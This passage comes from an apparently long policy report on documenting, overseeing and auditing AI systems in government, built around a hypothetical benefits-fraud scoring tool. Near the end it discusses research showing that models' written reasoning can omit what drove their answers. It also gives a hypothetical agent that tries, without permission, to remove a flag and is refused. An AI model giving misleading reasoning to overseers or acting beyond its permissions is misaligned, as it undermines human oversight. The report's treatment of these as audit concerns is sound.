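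### What else the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus left Article 14 and the duty to assign competent overseers unchanged, but it weakened the AI literacy duty, which applies to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support it, but don't have to guarantee any individual's level. Until the high-risk duties start, the literacy duty is the Act's only general requirement for training the caseworkers who use the fraud tool.

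Several changes reduce paperwork. Smaller vendors can use a simplified form for technical documentation. A public body can refer to parts of its data protection impact assessment in its fundamental rights assessment instead of repeating them. Both seem harmless, provided the referenced document covers the risk in question.

Another change makes it harder for outsiders to check a provider's decision that its Annex III system isn't high-risk. The provider must still register the system and state which exemption it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons in the database. Regulators can request the full assessment, but journalists and claimants have no summary to read. US agencies must publish a summary of comparable decisions.

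The Omnibus also directs equality bodies and similar authorities to request the Act's documents through the market surveillance authority. They can still ask an agency directly where other laws give them that power. An equality body that relies only on the AI Act would depend on how quickly the market surveillance authority passes on its request.

### Guidelines and standards

The Commission released draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, after an initial February deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The drafts help an agency work out whether the Act's duties apply, but not how to organise oversight. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, by the Cypriot organisation EOC, lists further guidelines that the Commission planned for 2026, covering the high-risk requirements, the obligations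 of deployers and a template for the fundamental rights assessment. The Omnibus now requires the Commission's guidelines to cover Article 26.

European standards should supply more of the detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, its system is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The standards on logging and human oversight are still drafts.

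The main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, sent the logging draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), to their national members for comment in May. It covers how to choose which events to log, how to store and protect the logs, and which events help a deployer monitor the system. It builds on an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which was also unfinished in June, though it had reached its final draft (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

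DIN, Germany's standards body, published the oversight draft in August and took comments until 7 October. The contents list in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes how quickly an overseer must react, what to do when overseers are overloaded, and systems that act too fast for a person to intervene. A clause on biometric matches covers keeping reviewers independent of each other, since a second reviewer who has seen the first one's answer may simply agree with it.

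### Testing whether oversight works

Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, but does not specify how to test whether they can. A vendor could therefore supply a stop button and a training page on automation bias without finding out whether an overseer would notice a fault. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, discusses possible approaches ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how effective oversight is.

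A checklist for the fraud tool might require that caseworkers can clear a flag and have attended training. The agency could meet both requirements even if its caseworkers upheld almost every flag. It would learn more from an experiment in which one group of caseworkers reviewed 100 old claims with known outcomes using the scores, and another group reviewed the same claims without them. If the group with scores wrongly rejected 40 honest claims and the other group rejected 15, the scores would be causing caseworkers to make mistakes. At 15 minutes per review, the test would take 50 hours, a tenth of the time the agency spends on flags each month.

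Defenders of the Act can reply that one law for medical devices, border checks and benefit claims shouldn't prescribe a single test, and that the details belong in standards. This seems to be happening. Article 9 already requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures set in advance. The draft oversight standard has a clause called "Testing for automation bias". The "Awareness. Forced error" section of the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, suggests planting mistakes to keep overseers alert.

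This is a good answer for vendors but only a partial one for agencies. A vendor can show that testers in a quiet room catch the tool's errors, but not that caseworkers with eight minutes per claim would do the same. Harmonised standards are voluntary and mainly help providers show that their systems comply. Article 26 lets deployers organise oversight as they choose and doesn't require them to test their overseers. The Commission could address much of this by advising public bodies, in its guidelines on Article 26, to test their overseers under normal workloads.

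## What should the file on each AI system contain?

An overseer can tell that a tool is misbehaving only by comparing its behavior with the record from testing. An auditor who arrives two years later needs to know what the agency knew when it approved the tool. OMB puts most of the records it requires into the impact assessment, while the EU AI Act leaves the technical documentation with the vendor. An agency can bring these records together in a file of ten documents, listed here in order from proposal to retirement. OMB requires a signature on only one of them, the risk acceptance, so the other signers are sensible but not legally required.

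| Document | Author | Signer | What an auditor can learn from it | Event that forces an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business case | Programme staff | Accountable owner | Why the agency wanted the tool and which law permits it | New purpose, new law or much higher costs |
| Data description | Vendor and agency data staff | Head of data | Where the data came from and whom they leave out | New training data, or a change in the claims data |
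| Test report | Testers from outside the development team | Lead tester | How often this version made mistakes, and on which claims | New version, or live results that differ from the test |
| Impact assessment | Owner's staff, with lawyers and privacy staff | Accountable owner | Whom the tool could harm and what the agency planned to do about it | Significant modification, or the scheduled review date |
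| Independent review | Independent reviewer | Independent reviewer | Which concerns the agency heard before launch | Revised impact assessment |
| Risk acceptance | Owner's staff | Official who accepts the risk | Who judged the remaining risks tolerable, and on what evidence | Higher risks, or a new owner |
| Operator instructions | Vendor and training staff | Overseer | What staff knew about the output when they used it | New version, or repeated misreadings |
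| Monitoring reports | Overseer's staff | Overseer | Whether the tool kept performing as it did in the test | Every month, and at once after a serious fault |
| Change and incident records | Whoever makes the change or finds the fault | Accountable owner | What changed or went wrong, and who responded | Every change or incident |
| Retirement record | Owner's staff and records staff | Accountable owner | Why use ended and what the agency can still retrieve | Deletion or transfer of stored material |

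### Before launch

The business case should start with the legal basis, since Robodebt had none. It should then compare the tool with what the agency does now. If the benefits agency's caseworkers pick 2,000 claims a month at random, they find about 20 frauds, because 1% of claims are fraudulent. The fraud tool would help them find 280 with the same number of reviews. The case for the tool is much weaker if they already find 150 by following up tip-offs.

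OMB's memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires agencies buying AI to identify foreseeable uses and make an initial judgement about whether any is likely to be high-impact. If one is, the agency must tell vendors what documentation it will need, such as the information needed to complete the impact assessment.

The data description covers where the data came from, what period they span, how they were cleaned and what is missing. For the fraud tool, the most important entry is how past claims were labelled "fraudulent". The labels come from investigations, so if investigators concentrated on one district for years, the data contain more known fraud from that district. The tool may then learn to flag people who live there, whether or not they commit more fraud than people elsewhere.

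The test report should identify the exact version of the tool, the score that triggers a flag and the claims the testers used. It should also give the sample size and a range for the catch rate, because even a large sample may contain few frauds. A random sample of 5,000 old claims contains only about 50. If the tool catches 35 of them, its measured catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

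In independent evaluations, OMB requires agencies to use test data they defined themselves, which the vendor should not have access to. If the vendor runs a test instead, the agency must ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable.

### The impact assessment

For high-impact AI, OMB lists seven elements as the minimum:

1. the purpose and expected benefit, with metrics or qualitative analysis, compared with the agency's existing process
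2. the quality and suitability of the data and the model
3. the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the planned safeguards
4. the schedule and procedures for reassessment
5. the costs and any expected savings
6. the results of the independent review
7. the risk acceptance, with a signature

Under the second element, the agency must state whether it will publish the data and describe any information in it about groups protected by federal anti-discrimination law. Under the third, it must consider the effects of not using AI as well as of using it. Without the fraud tool, random checks would put 1,980 honest claimants a month through a review, more than the 1,720 whom the tool flags. The agency should therefore concentrate on the effects of the flag itself, beyond those of the review. Unlike a randomly chosen claim, a flagged one gives the caseworker a reason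 for suspicion, so the caseworker may hold the payment or read an innocent gap in the paperwork as evidence of fraud.

ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025), international standard 42005, covers similar topics for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It is guidance, so unlike OMB's list it is not binding.

| | OMB's seven elements | ISO/IEC 42005's headings |
|---|---|---|
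| Use | Purpose and expected benefit | Purpose, intended uses and unintended uses |
| Data and model | Quality and suitability | Separate parts on data and on algorithms and models |
| Setting | Not a separate element | Places, languages, complexity and constraints |
| People | Effects on the public's rights | Directly affected people and other interested parties |
| Failure and misuse | Not a separate element | System failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse |
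| Costs | Direct costs and expected savings | No separate heading |
| Independent review | Required | No separate heading |
| Approval | Signature accepting the risk | Approval process |

The standard covers how people will really use the system better than OMB does. This includes foreseeable misuse, which is a use that the developer didn't intend but could have predicted, such as a manager paying claimants with low fraud scores first. Because OMB is stronger on who checks and who signs, an agency could take its reviewer and signature requirements from OMB and its headings from the standard, which comes with a sample template.

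Neither list has a heading for the agency's legal authority to make the decision. ISO/IEC's final draft of January 2025 includes applicable law among the factors that shape an assessment, but a government body needs a direct answer on whether it has that authority. The benefits agency should attach the legal advice itself, because a summary can leave out doubts expressed in the advice.

The same draft has a longer list of reasons to reassess, including changes to a system's users, data, performance or surroundings, and to laws, contracts and internal policies. It also advises organisations to reassess before they make the change.

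### From approval to retirement

The reviewer's comments should go into the file unedited, with the owner's answer beside each one, so that an auditor can see why the owner rejected a warning. One page is enough for the risk acceptance if it gives the tool's version, the remaining risks in numbers, any conditions and an end date.

Operator instructions explain what the output means, what staff may do with it and whom to call. The agency should keep earlier versions of these instructions, as it should with old register entries.

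Monitoring reports compare live results with the test. Missed fraud is the hardest to monitor because it lies among the 38,000 claims the tool doesn't flag. If the agency checked 500 of those at random each month, it would expect to find one or two frauds, too few to detect a trend. Over a year it would find about 19, enough for a rough estimate, and the checks would take caseworkers 1,500 hours.

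A change record gives the old and new versions, the reason for the change, the test results and the exact time of the switch. An incident record should cover who noticed the fault, how many people it affected and what the agency did for them, because an agency that doesn't record its help can fix the software and overlook the people affected.

OMB recommends that agencies set criteria in advance, where practicable, for retiring an AI system, such as rising costs or falling performance. Once an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should agree with the vendor on what data the agency will receive, in what format, and when its access ends. Records law also applies, but it won't settle every case. Graham (2026) reports in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* that the archives' new guidance offers no "one size fits all" approach.

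### Datasheets, model cards and internal audits

Much of this file is based on formats that researchers designed between 2018 and 2020. Timnit Gebru and colleagues circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018 and published it in 2021. They took the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing their performance. Their datasheet is a set of questions about why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, which uses suit it and who maintains it.

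In January 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents on a model's intended use, performance and limits. They recommended reporting results separately for different groups of people. This matters for the fraud tool because it could flag 4% of honest claimants overall but 2% in one group and 9% in another. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), later variants included data cards and interactive model cards in 2022 and, in 2023, linked formats that make documentation easier to trace.

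Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues built an audit around such documents in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). In their method, an internal team examines a system before launch in five stages:

- Scoping: establish the purpose and the possible harms.
- Mapping: identify the people involved and how the system works.
- Artifact collection: gather the datasheets, model cards and design records.
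- Testing: look for failures, especially those with serious consequences.
- Reflection: weigh the results and decide what the developers must fix.

Each stage produces its own documents, so others can retrace the audit. Raji and colleagues illustrated the method with invented examples, which show how to carry out an audit but not whether it reduces harm. A government agency can use the method for its independent review, but it still needs outsiders to check the result because the method's auditors work for the organisation they audit.

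Datasheets and model cards describe a dataset or a model, not what an agency does with it. The NIST draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) leaves out whole systems because NIST considers documentation practices at that level less mature. An agency therefore has to write its own account of how it uses the system.

OMB's December 2025 memorandum requires US agencies buying large language models to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy; model, system or data cards; user guides; and a way to send feedback. OMB notes that vendors seldom produce all three kinds of card. The requirement doesn't automatically cover the fraud tool, which only produces a score, but it would apply if the vendor added a language model to summarise flagged claims. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

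### How complete are the documents in practice?

Much of the recent evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) reports that the site had 2,305,649 models in December 2025. About a third of them (753,881) had no README, the file that normally holds a model's documentation, and about 1.5 million had no tag for the task they perform. Most models on the site have very few downloads, so many of those with gaps are probably experiments that nobody relies on.

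Developers who write model cards tend to cover the technical basics. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics. Fewer covered the two topics a caseworker needs most. Roughly 60% covered uses for which the model is unsuitable, and only about 20% covered how to interpret its workings.

A completed field can also be nearly useless. An entry such as "Limitations: see website" would still count as filled in. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) studied machine-readable lists of what goes into a model and found large gaps in the information on datasets, limitations and safety. It also found that counting filled-in fields can overstate quality.

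A thorough card doesn't guarantee a good model either. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared the cards of 500 models with the models' performance and found only a weak positive correlation. Bajcsy and Keyrouz measured how closely cards matched an earlier outline of NIST's templates. In two samples, models with closer-matching cards tended to have more downloads, with correlations of about 0.3, but this didn't hold among the most popular models. Their figures are rough. They list "number" and "available" among the template words that never occur in 1.5 million README files, which can't be right.

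These studies cover developers' cards, not government impact assessments, so they can't show how well agencies document their systems. But they give an agency reason to ask its vendor specific questions about data and limits instead of just accepting the card that comes with the product.

### Can software keep the file current?

Several projects try to automate the work. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) uses a language model to produce cards, and *MetaGAI* provides a benchmark for systems that do this. *AI Transparency Atlas* proposes software that evaluates cards in real time. Bajcsy and Keyrouz want to keep the templates up to date by comparing them with the words developers use in their cards, but they conclude that a person still has to make the changes.

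Amironesei and Dunietz recommend publishing a machine-readable version of each document alongside one for people, partly because it makes automation easier. Documents that an organisation presents as current should match the latest version of the model, and the organisation should decide how to store and label older ones.

Automation suits facts that a computer already holds, such as version numbers, test dates and monthly flags. Software could also warn the overseer that the fraud tool's model is newer than its impact assessment. But it can't determine why the claims director accepted a risk, and a language model asked to fill in an empty "limitations" field may write something plausible that nobody has tested. A person should write those reasons and check any generated text before signing.

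### The fraud tool's file

Suppose the benefits agency launches its tool on 1 February. By the summer, the file might look like this:

| Document | Date | Main contents | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business case | 8 September | Legal advice attached; 280 frauds found a month, against 20 from random checks | Claims director |
| Data description | 20 October | Three years of claims; fraud labels come mostly from city offices | Head of data |
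| Test report, version 1 | 24 November | Model 3.1, claims from two offices; flags 3% of honest claims | Lead tester |
| Impact assessment, version 1 | 8 December | About 1,190 honest claimants flagged a month; payments continue during review | Claims director |
| Independent review | 15 December | Two offices are too few; test again before launch | Independent reviewer |
| Test report, version 2 | 12 January | Model 3.1, 5,000 claims from all offices; catches 35 of 50 frauds, flags 215 of 4,950 honest claims | Lead tester |
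| Impact assessment, version 2 | 19 January | Estimate rises to 1,720 honest claimants a month | Claims director |
| Risk acceptance | 26 January | Up to 2,000 honest claimants flagged a month, with model 3.1 only, for one year | Claims director |
| Operator instructions | 28 January | Most flags concern honest people; a flag is not evidence | Overseer |
| Monitoring reports | Monthly from 5 March | Flags by district, flags cleared, sample of unflagged claims; suspend scoring above 3,000 flags | Overseer |
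| Incident record | 14 April | Software fault delays 60 payments; agency pays them and writes to the claimants | Claims director |
| Retirement record, draft | 26 January | Vendor keeps model 3.1 usable until the last appeal ends | Claims director |

An auditor can see from the dates that the reviewer objected on 15 December, the agency tested again, and the estimate of wrongly flagged people rose by 530 before anyone accepted the risk. If the agency had kept only the latest version of each document, this history would be lost. If every document were dated 31 January, the auditor should ask when the agency really wrote them.

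### When the vendor replaces the model

In June, the vendor announces that model 4.0 will replace model 3.1 on 1 July and will find more fraud. The agency runs the new model on the same 5,000 claims.

| | Model 3.1 | Model 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught in the test | 35 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Honest claims flagged in the test | 215 of 4,950 | 495 of 4,950 |
| Expected frauds caught a month | 280 | 320 |
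| Expected honest claimants flagged a month | 1,720 | 3,960 |
| Hours of review a month | 500 | 1,070 |

The vendor's announcement may be true, though five extra frauds in a test of 50 could be luck. The increase in wrongly flagged claims is far too large to explain that way. The new model would break the limit in the director's risk acceptance and exceed the overseer's threshold of 3,000 flags in its first month. It is also a significant modification under OMB's definition, so the agency has to follow the reassessment procedures in its impact assessment.

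The agency can keep the purpose and legal basis in the business case, but it has to revise the costs. The vendor must describe the new training data. The testers write a new report, ideally covering recent claims too, and if the agency raises the score that triggers a flag, they have to test at the new score too. The owner's staff then update the impact assessment, the reviewer reads the changed parts, and the director decides whether to sign again. The director could refuse and ask to stay on model 3.1.

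Caseworkers need new instructions because a score of 90 may not mean the same thing on both models. The overseer needs a new baseline and shouldn't average June with July. The agency has to record the exact time of the switch and keep model 3.1 available for appeals against earlier decisions.

All this takes weeks, so the agency needs advance notice. OMB encourages agencies to require that new versions meet performance standards before vendors deploy them, or that vendors return to the previous version if the new one falls short. It also tells agencies to consider requiring notice of new features. These terms protect the benefits agency only if they are in the contract. Without them, the agency may not learn about model 4.0 until flagged claims pile up.

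### Paperwork written after the fact

Sceptics argue that staff will fill in the file shortly before an audit, copying phrases from the last one, and that the time would be better spent on testing. Experience with surgical checklists suggests this worry is reasonable. A 2009 study of eight hospitals by Alex Haynes and colleagues found that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after surgeons began using a checklist. When Ontario required checklists, its hospitals reported high compliance, but a 2014 study by David Urbach and colleagues found that the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff may have ticked the boxes without changing how they worked, though researchers still disagree about the reason.

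Some features make a file harder to fake. The records system, not the author, should date each version and prevent anyone from overwriting it. The test report should link to the stored test claims and include their hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the claims. An auditor can then run model 3.1 on the same claims and check whether it flags 215 honest ones. *Model Hubs and Beyond* similarly compared the scores in developers' cards with the scores it measured.

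Amironesei and Dunietz advise organisations to write documentation throughout a project and save partial versions at milestones. They also suggest appointing someone to coordinate the work without leaving that person to write everything. They think staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions, which is plausible, but they don't measure the effect.

The evidence that these features help is mostly indirect. The best support for dated commitments comes from clinical trials. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large US trials on heart disease and found that 17 of 30 published before 2000 reported a significant benefit. Among later trials, which had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over those years, but the drop is consistent with researchers no longer being able to choose their measure after seeing the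 results. The benefits agency could apply the same rule by recording the highest acceptable number of false flags before it runs the test.

The evidence for signatures is weaker. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top, but the journal retracted it in 2021 over fabricated data. A signature before launch is still worth having because an auditor can see from it whom to ask, even if signing doesn't make the signer more careful.

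The sceptics are right that a long file is not necessarily a good one, and a low-risk tool may need only a page. An auditor can quickly check whether evidence supports the fraud tool's file by picking one figure from the risk acceptance, such as the 1,720 honest claimants, and asking the agency to trace it back to the test claims.

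## Can a single decision be reconstructed afterwards?

The file on an AI system shows how the agency tested and approved it, but not why one claimant's payment stopped on a particular day. To find that out, an appeal body or auditor needs the decision log, which records what the system received, what it produced and what people then did in each case. An agency with a good log can reconstruct most decisions, though it often can't make the system repeat them. US records law doesn't require agencies to keep everything an auditor might want. If a vendor runs the system, the agency may get only the records its contract entitles it to.

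### The record of one claim

Suppose the fraud tool's vendor has added a language model that summarises flagged claims for caseworkers. On 12 May, the tool flags claim 48213. The next day, a caseworker reads the summary and stops the payment, and in October the claimant appeals. A log that lets the appeal body rebuild the decision might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question that has no answer without it |
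|---|---|---|
| Input | Claim form of 9 May, reporting wages of $600 a month from one employer | Did the claimant report the wages correctly? |
| Data version | Payroll data as of 1 May: $600 from Hill Bakery and $600 from Hill Foods | What did the agency's data show at the time? |
| Model version and settings | Scoring model 3.1, which flags scores of 80 or more; exact version of the summary model, with randomness set to zero | Did the agency test and approve this version? |
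| Prompt | Summary template 7, with the claim form and payroll data attached | Did the agency's own instructions steer the summary towards suspicion? |
| Output | Score of 91; "Claimant has an undeclared second job" | What did the caseworker have on the screen? |
| Person | Caseworker 112, who opened the score and summary but not the payroll data | Who can explain the decision, and what did they look at? |
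| Action | Stopped the payment | Did the caseworker follow the flag or overrule it? |
| Reason | "Undeclared second job" | Did the caseworker have any grounds beyond the flag? |
| Time | Scored 12 May, 10:42; opened 13 May, 14:05; payment stopped 14:11 | How long did the check take? |

This lets the appeal body work out what went wrong. Hill Bakery had changed its name to Hill Foods in April, and the payroll data listed the same job under both names. The language model described the duplicate as a second job, and the caseworker accepted that description after six minutes, without opening the payroll data. The agency can then search the log for other employees of the bakery.

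The data version is easy to overlook. If the payroll office removed the duplicate in June and the agency had stored only a link to the live data, the appeal body would see one job and might conclude that the caseworker had invented the other.

The field for the caseworker's reason is the one most likely to be useless. If caseworkers pick "fraud suspected" from a menu, they only repeat the system's flag. A sentence that identifies the evidence takes longer to write, but it lets an appeal body check that evidence.

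The agency also needs a shorter record for each of the 38,000 claims the tool doesn't flag, with at least the score, the model version and the time. Otherwise an auditor can't check whether the tool scored similar claims alike.

### Protecting the log from later changes

An auditor can trust a log only if nobody could have secretly changed it after a complaint arrived. For instance, a caseworker's supervisor might want to change the recorded opening time from 14:05 to 13:05 so that a six-minute check appears to have taken more than an hour.

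Staff cannot change or delete a record in write-once storage until a date the agency has set. They correct a mistake by adding a new record. This would stop a supervisor from tampering with records, but it might not stop an administrator who can switch logging off or set an early expiry date.

Chained hashes help expose changes that the storage failed to prevent. The software computes each record's hash, a short code, from the record and the previous hash, so changing one record changes every later hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 64-character codes. A toy rule shows the principle. It multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the new record's number and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the log's previous code was 200.

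| Record | Calculation | Code | Code if the opening time becomes 13:05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 91 | 200 × 7 + 91 = 1,491 | 491 | 491 |
| Claim opened at 14:05 | 491 × 7 + 1,405 = 4,842 | 842 | 742 |
| Payment stopped at 14:11 | 842 × 7 + 1,411 = 7,305 | 305 | 605 |

If the supervisor changes only the time, the record no longer matches its code. If the supervisor also recomputes the later codes, the chain is consistent again but ends in 605 instead of 305. Someone outside the supervisor's control therefore has to hold the original 305. For example, the agency could send the day's last code each night to its inspector general, the internal watchdog. The toy rule has only 1,000 possible codes, so a forger could soon find a change that produces the right one, but SHA-256 has far too many possible codes for that.

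These protections don't ensure that a record is true. If the caseworker types a false reason, the chain preserves it. The chain also can't reveal that the software failed to write a record, but the agency can check for missing records by comparing totals. If it paid or refused 40,000 claims in May and the log holds 39,940 scores, it needs to explain why 60 claims have no score in the log.

### Storing a decision and running it again

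The stored log is evidence of what the caseworker saw. Someone has to rerun the system to find out whether the tool would have flagged the claim if the payroll data had listed the bakery only once. This is fairly easy for the scoring model, because the same version normally gives the same score for the same input and settings, and the vendor has agreed to keep model 3.1 usable until the last appeal ends. If the score falls from 91 to 40 without the duplicate, the duplicate caused the flag.

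The summary is harder to reproduce because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Even with the randomness set to zero, answers can vary because a server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can affect how it rounds its calculations. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent an openly available model the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly. An agency that rents a model can't make that change itself.

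An auditor can still use repeated runs to find the likely cause of a statement in the summary. If the summary mentions a second job in 90 of 100 runs with the duplicate and in 2 of 100 without it, the duplicate probably caused the mention. But the caseworker read only one of the possible summaries, and the auditor can identify it only from the log.

Repeating a run also requires that the model still be available. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Law Zava, 2026) reports that Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of its Claude Sonnet model on 30 November, 61 days later. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals service, which customers use to test models, to shut down on the same day. If the agency had used that Claude model in May, it could no longer run it for an appeal heard in December.

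It can even be unclear which model to run. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks AI companies' documents, a routing system in OpenAI's GPT-5, not the user, decides which of several sub-models answers a request. A log entry of "GPT-5" would not identify the sub-model that wrote the summary. An agency that needs to repeat its decisions can avoid both problems by running a model on its own servers and keeping a copy, if it will pay for the servers and staff.

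### What the National Archives requires agencies to keep

US agencies may destroy federal records only under a schedule that the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) has approved. NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (memorandum, 21 August 2026) explains how this applies to AI. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, because the information must also be preserved, or worth preserving, as evidence of the agency's work or for its content.

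NARA therefore tells agencies to consider what staff did with the material, such as whether they relied on it in a decision, shared it or saved it in an agency system. Text that stays only on the servers of ChatGPT or Claude isn't necessarily a record. The score and summary for claim 48213 are very likely records, because the agency saved them and the caseworker relied on them. If the vendor's model is an ordinary commercial product, it isn't a record, so the memorandum doesn't require the agency to keep model 3.1 for a rerun.

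If an employee turns on a log of her own queries only to refresh her memory, and nobody uses it to make decisions, NARA considers it likely to be a personal file. A log of all employees' AI use isn't automatically a record either, but it becomes one if, for example, the agency captures part of it to investigate someone.

Agencies can also destroy some records early. A "transitory" record is one the agency needs for less than 180 days and doesn't need for any financial or legal obligation. Staff can destroy it once they no longer need it. An "intermediary" record is one they used to create a later record, and they can destroy it once the later one exists.

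NARA's reasoning matches how agencies treat paper, where they don't have to keep every rough note or uncirculated draft. In one of NARA's examples, an employee asks an AI platform some questions for a white paper, then changes topic and never uses the answers. If every such exchange were a federal record, agencies would have to store and schedule a huge amount of trivial material.

An auditor could object that nobody knows which logs matter until something goes wrong. If a log becomes a record only when an investigator captures it, the agency may already have lawfully deleted it. Discarded answers can matter too. A caseworker might ask a chatbot about a claim three times, get two answers in the claimant's favour and act on the third. NARA considers results the agency doesn't act on unlikely to be records, so the auditor might find only the answer that supported the decision.

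Under General Records Schedule 5.2, a record isn't intermediary if the agency needs it as evidence of decision-making. The memorandum leaves out this condition, so staff who read only the memorandum could treat the summary of claim 48213 as intermediary and delete it once the caseworker has written the decision letter.

The objection is sound, but it applies mostly to relying on records law alone. The memorandum expressly sets no policy on AI governance, privacy or security, so it doesn't specify what an agency should log to make its decisions auditable. The agency can fill most of the gaps itself, because NARA treats material an agency decides it must keep for legal or business needs as a federal record. For example, an agency may require its freedom-of-information staff to keep the prompts they used to search for documents, in case they have to describe the search in a sworn declaration.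 The benefits agency could likewise require every prompt and answer about a claim to go into the claim's file, including answers the caseworker rejected.

### When the vendor holds the logs

A retention rule helps an agency only if the agency has a right to the log. OMB's memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, covers contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025 and extensions of older contracts since then. Under these contracts, agencies must be able to monitor and evaluate a system regularly, for example every quarter, and vendors must provide the access and time for independent evaluations. OMB also tells agencies to ensure that the components needed to operate and monitor the system stay available as long as necessary.

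OMB doesn't list case-by-case logs among the required terms, so a vendor could support quarterly tests of accuracy and still have no record of claim 48213. Another term lets vendors keep agency data only when reasonably necessary for the contract's purposes. This protects claimants, but a vendor could cite it as a reason to delete logs after a month. The benefits agency should list keeping the log among the purposes in the contract, or have the vendor transfer the records every night.

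The General Services Administration (GSA) has a more specific clause for language models. It issued the clause as a deviation from its purchasing regulations, ahead of formal rulemaking, effective 19 October 2026. Contracting officers could use it earlier and can add it to existing contracts, as Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, it covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause would therefore cover the fraud tool's summaries, but not a tool that only produced scores from a conventional model.

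As Law Zava describes the clause, the contractor must provide a summary of the system's recorded intermediate actions, its choice of model for each request, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. The agency must be able to obtain this, along with an administrative audit trail, through a documented software interface. Recording the choice of model would help identify which model wrote a summary. However, the duty covers only functions that the system performs and records. If a required capability doesn't exist when the agency awards the contract, the contractor can offer a temporary substitute and use best efforts to develop the required capability. Law Zava sensibly suggests requesting one of these summaries during a pilot to see what is missing.

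When a model is being withdrawn, the clause also requires the contractor to make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the replacement alongside the old model for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. The benefits agency could use that time to rerun claims under appeal. But if another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement once it is available.

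At the end of the contract, the contractor must permanently delete government data, including copies and backups, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. An agency that hasn't exported its logs by then could lose them.

Much of the public reaction concerned political bias and data protection. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says the final terms improve significantly on the drafts and provide a stronger basis for protecting government data. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomes a clearer definition of data that reveal how the government works. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, sees many improvements but thinks several parts could still hamper technology companies that sell to government.

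A less prominent dispute, over whether logs count as data outputs, matters more for auditors. Some commenters wanted the clause's definition of data outputs to exclude system-generated data such as logs and metadata, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The final definition excludes "technical system-level generated information", Wiley notes, and a vendor could argue that this covers many logs. The clause still gives the agency access to an audit trail, but an agency that wants to keep the logs for years, or give them to a court, should secure that right in the contract instead of relying on the definition.

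### Can a model's stated reasoning explain its answer?

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer. GSA warns in its clause that the summary of a system's steps is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", which matters if an agency wants to store the written reasoning as the reason for the output.

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) cites an experiment in which reordering multiple-choice options changed models' answers in up to 36% of cases. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the order and justified whichever answer they had chosen. In other experiments, models made mistakes in the written steps but still reached the right answer, so those steps can't have been the whole process.

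The text can still be useful. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that most safety analyses don't need a complete account of a model's thinking. It treats the text as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning. For claim 48213, the scratchpad might show that the model had listed Hill Bakery and Hill Foods as separate employers, so an auditor would know where to look.

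Agencies often can't store the full text of a model's reasoning. The GPT and Gemini models and the newer Claude models tested in *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* provide only a summary of it. An auditor can more reliably establish what a system did, because other software can record its actions independently.

### Agents that take many steps

A single score needs one record, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps on one claim. Suppose the agency had used an agent to check claim 48213 before the caseworker opened it:

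| Step | What the agent did | Permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the claim | Read claims assigned to caseworker 112 | Found one reported job |
| 2 | Looked up the claimant's wages | Read payroll data | Found two employers |
| 3 | Searched the company register | Read approved websites | Found the change of name |
| 4 | Tried to remove the flag | None | System refused |
| 5 | Drafted a note recommending that the caseworker clear the claim | Write drafts | Caseworker 112 approved it at 14:20 |

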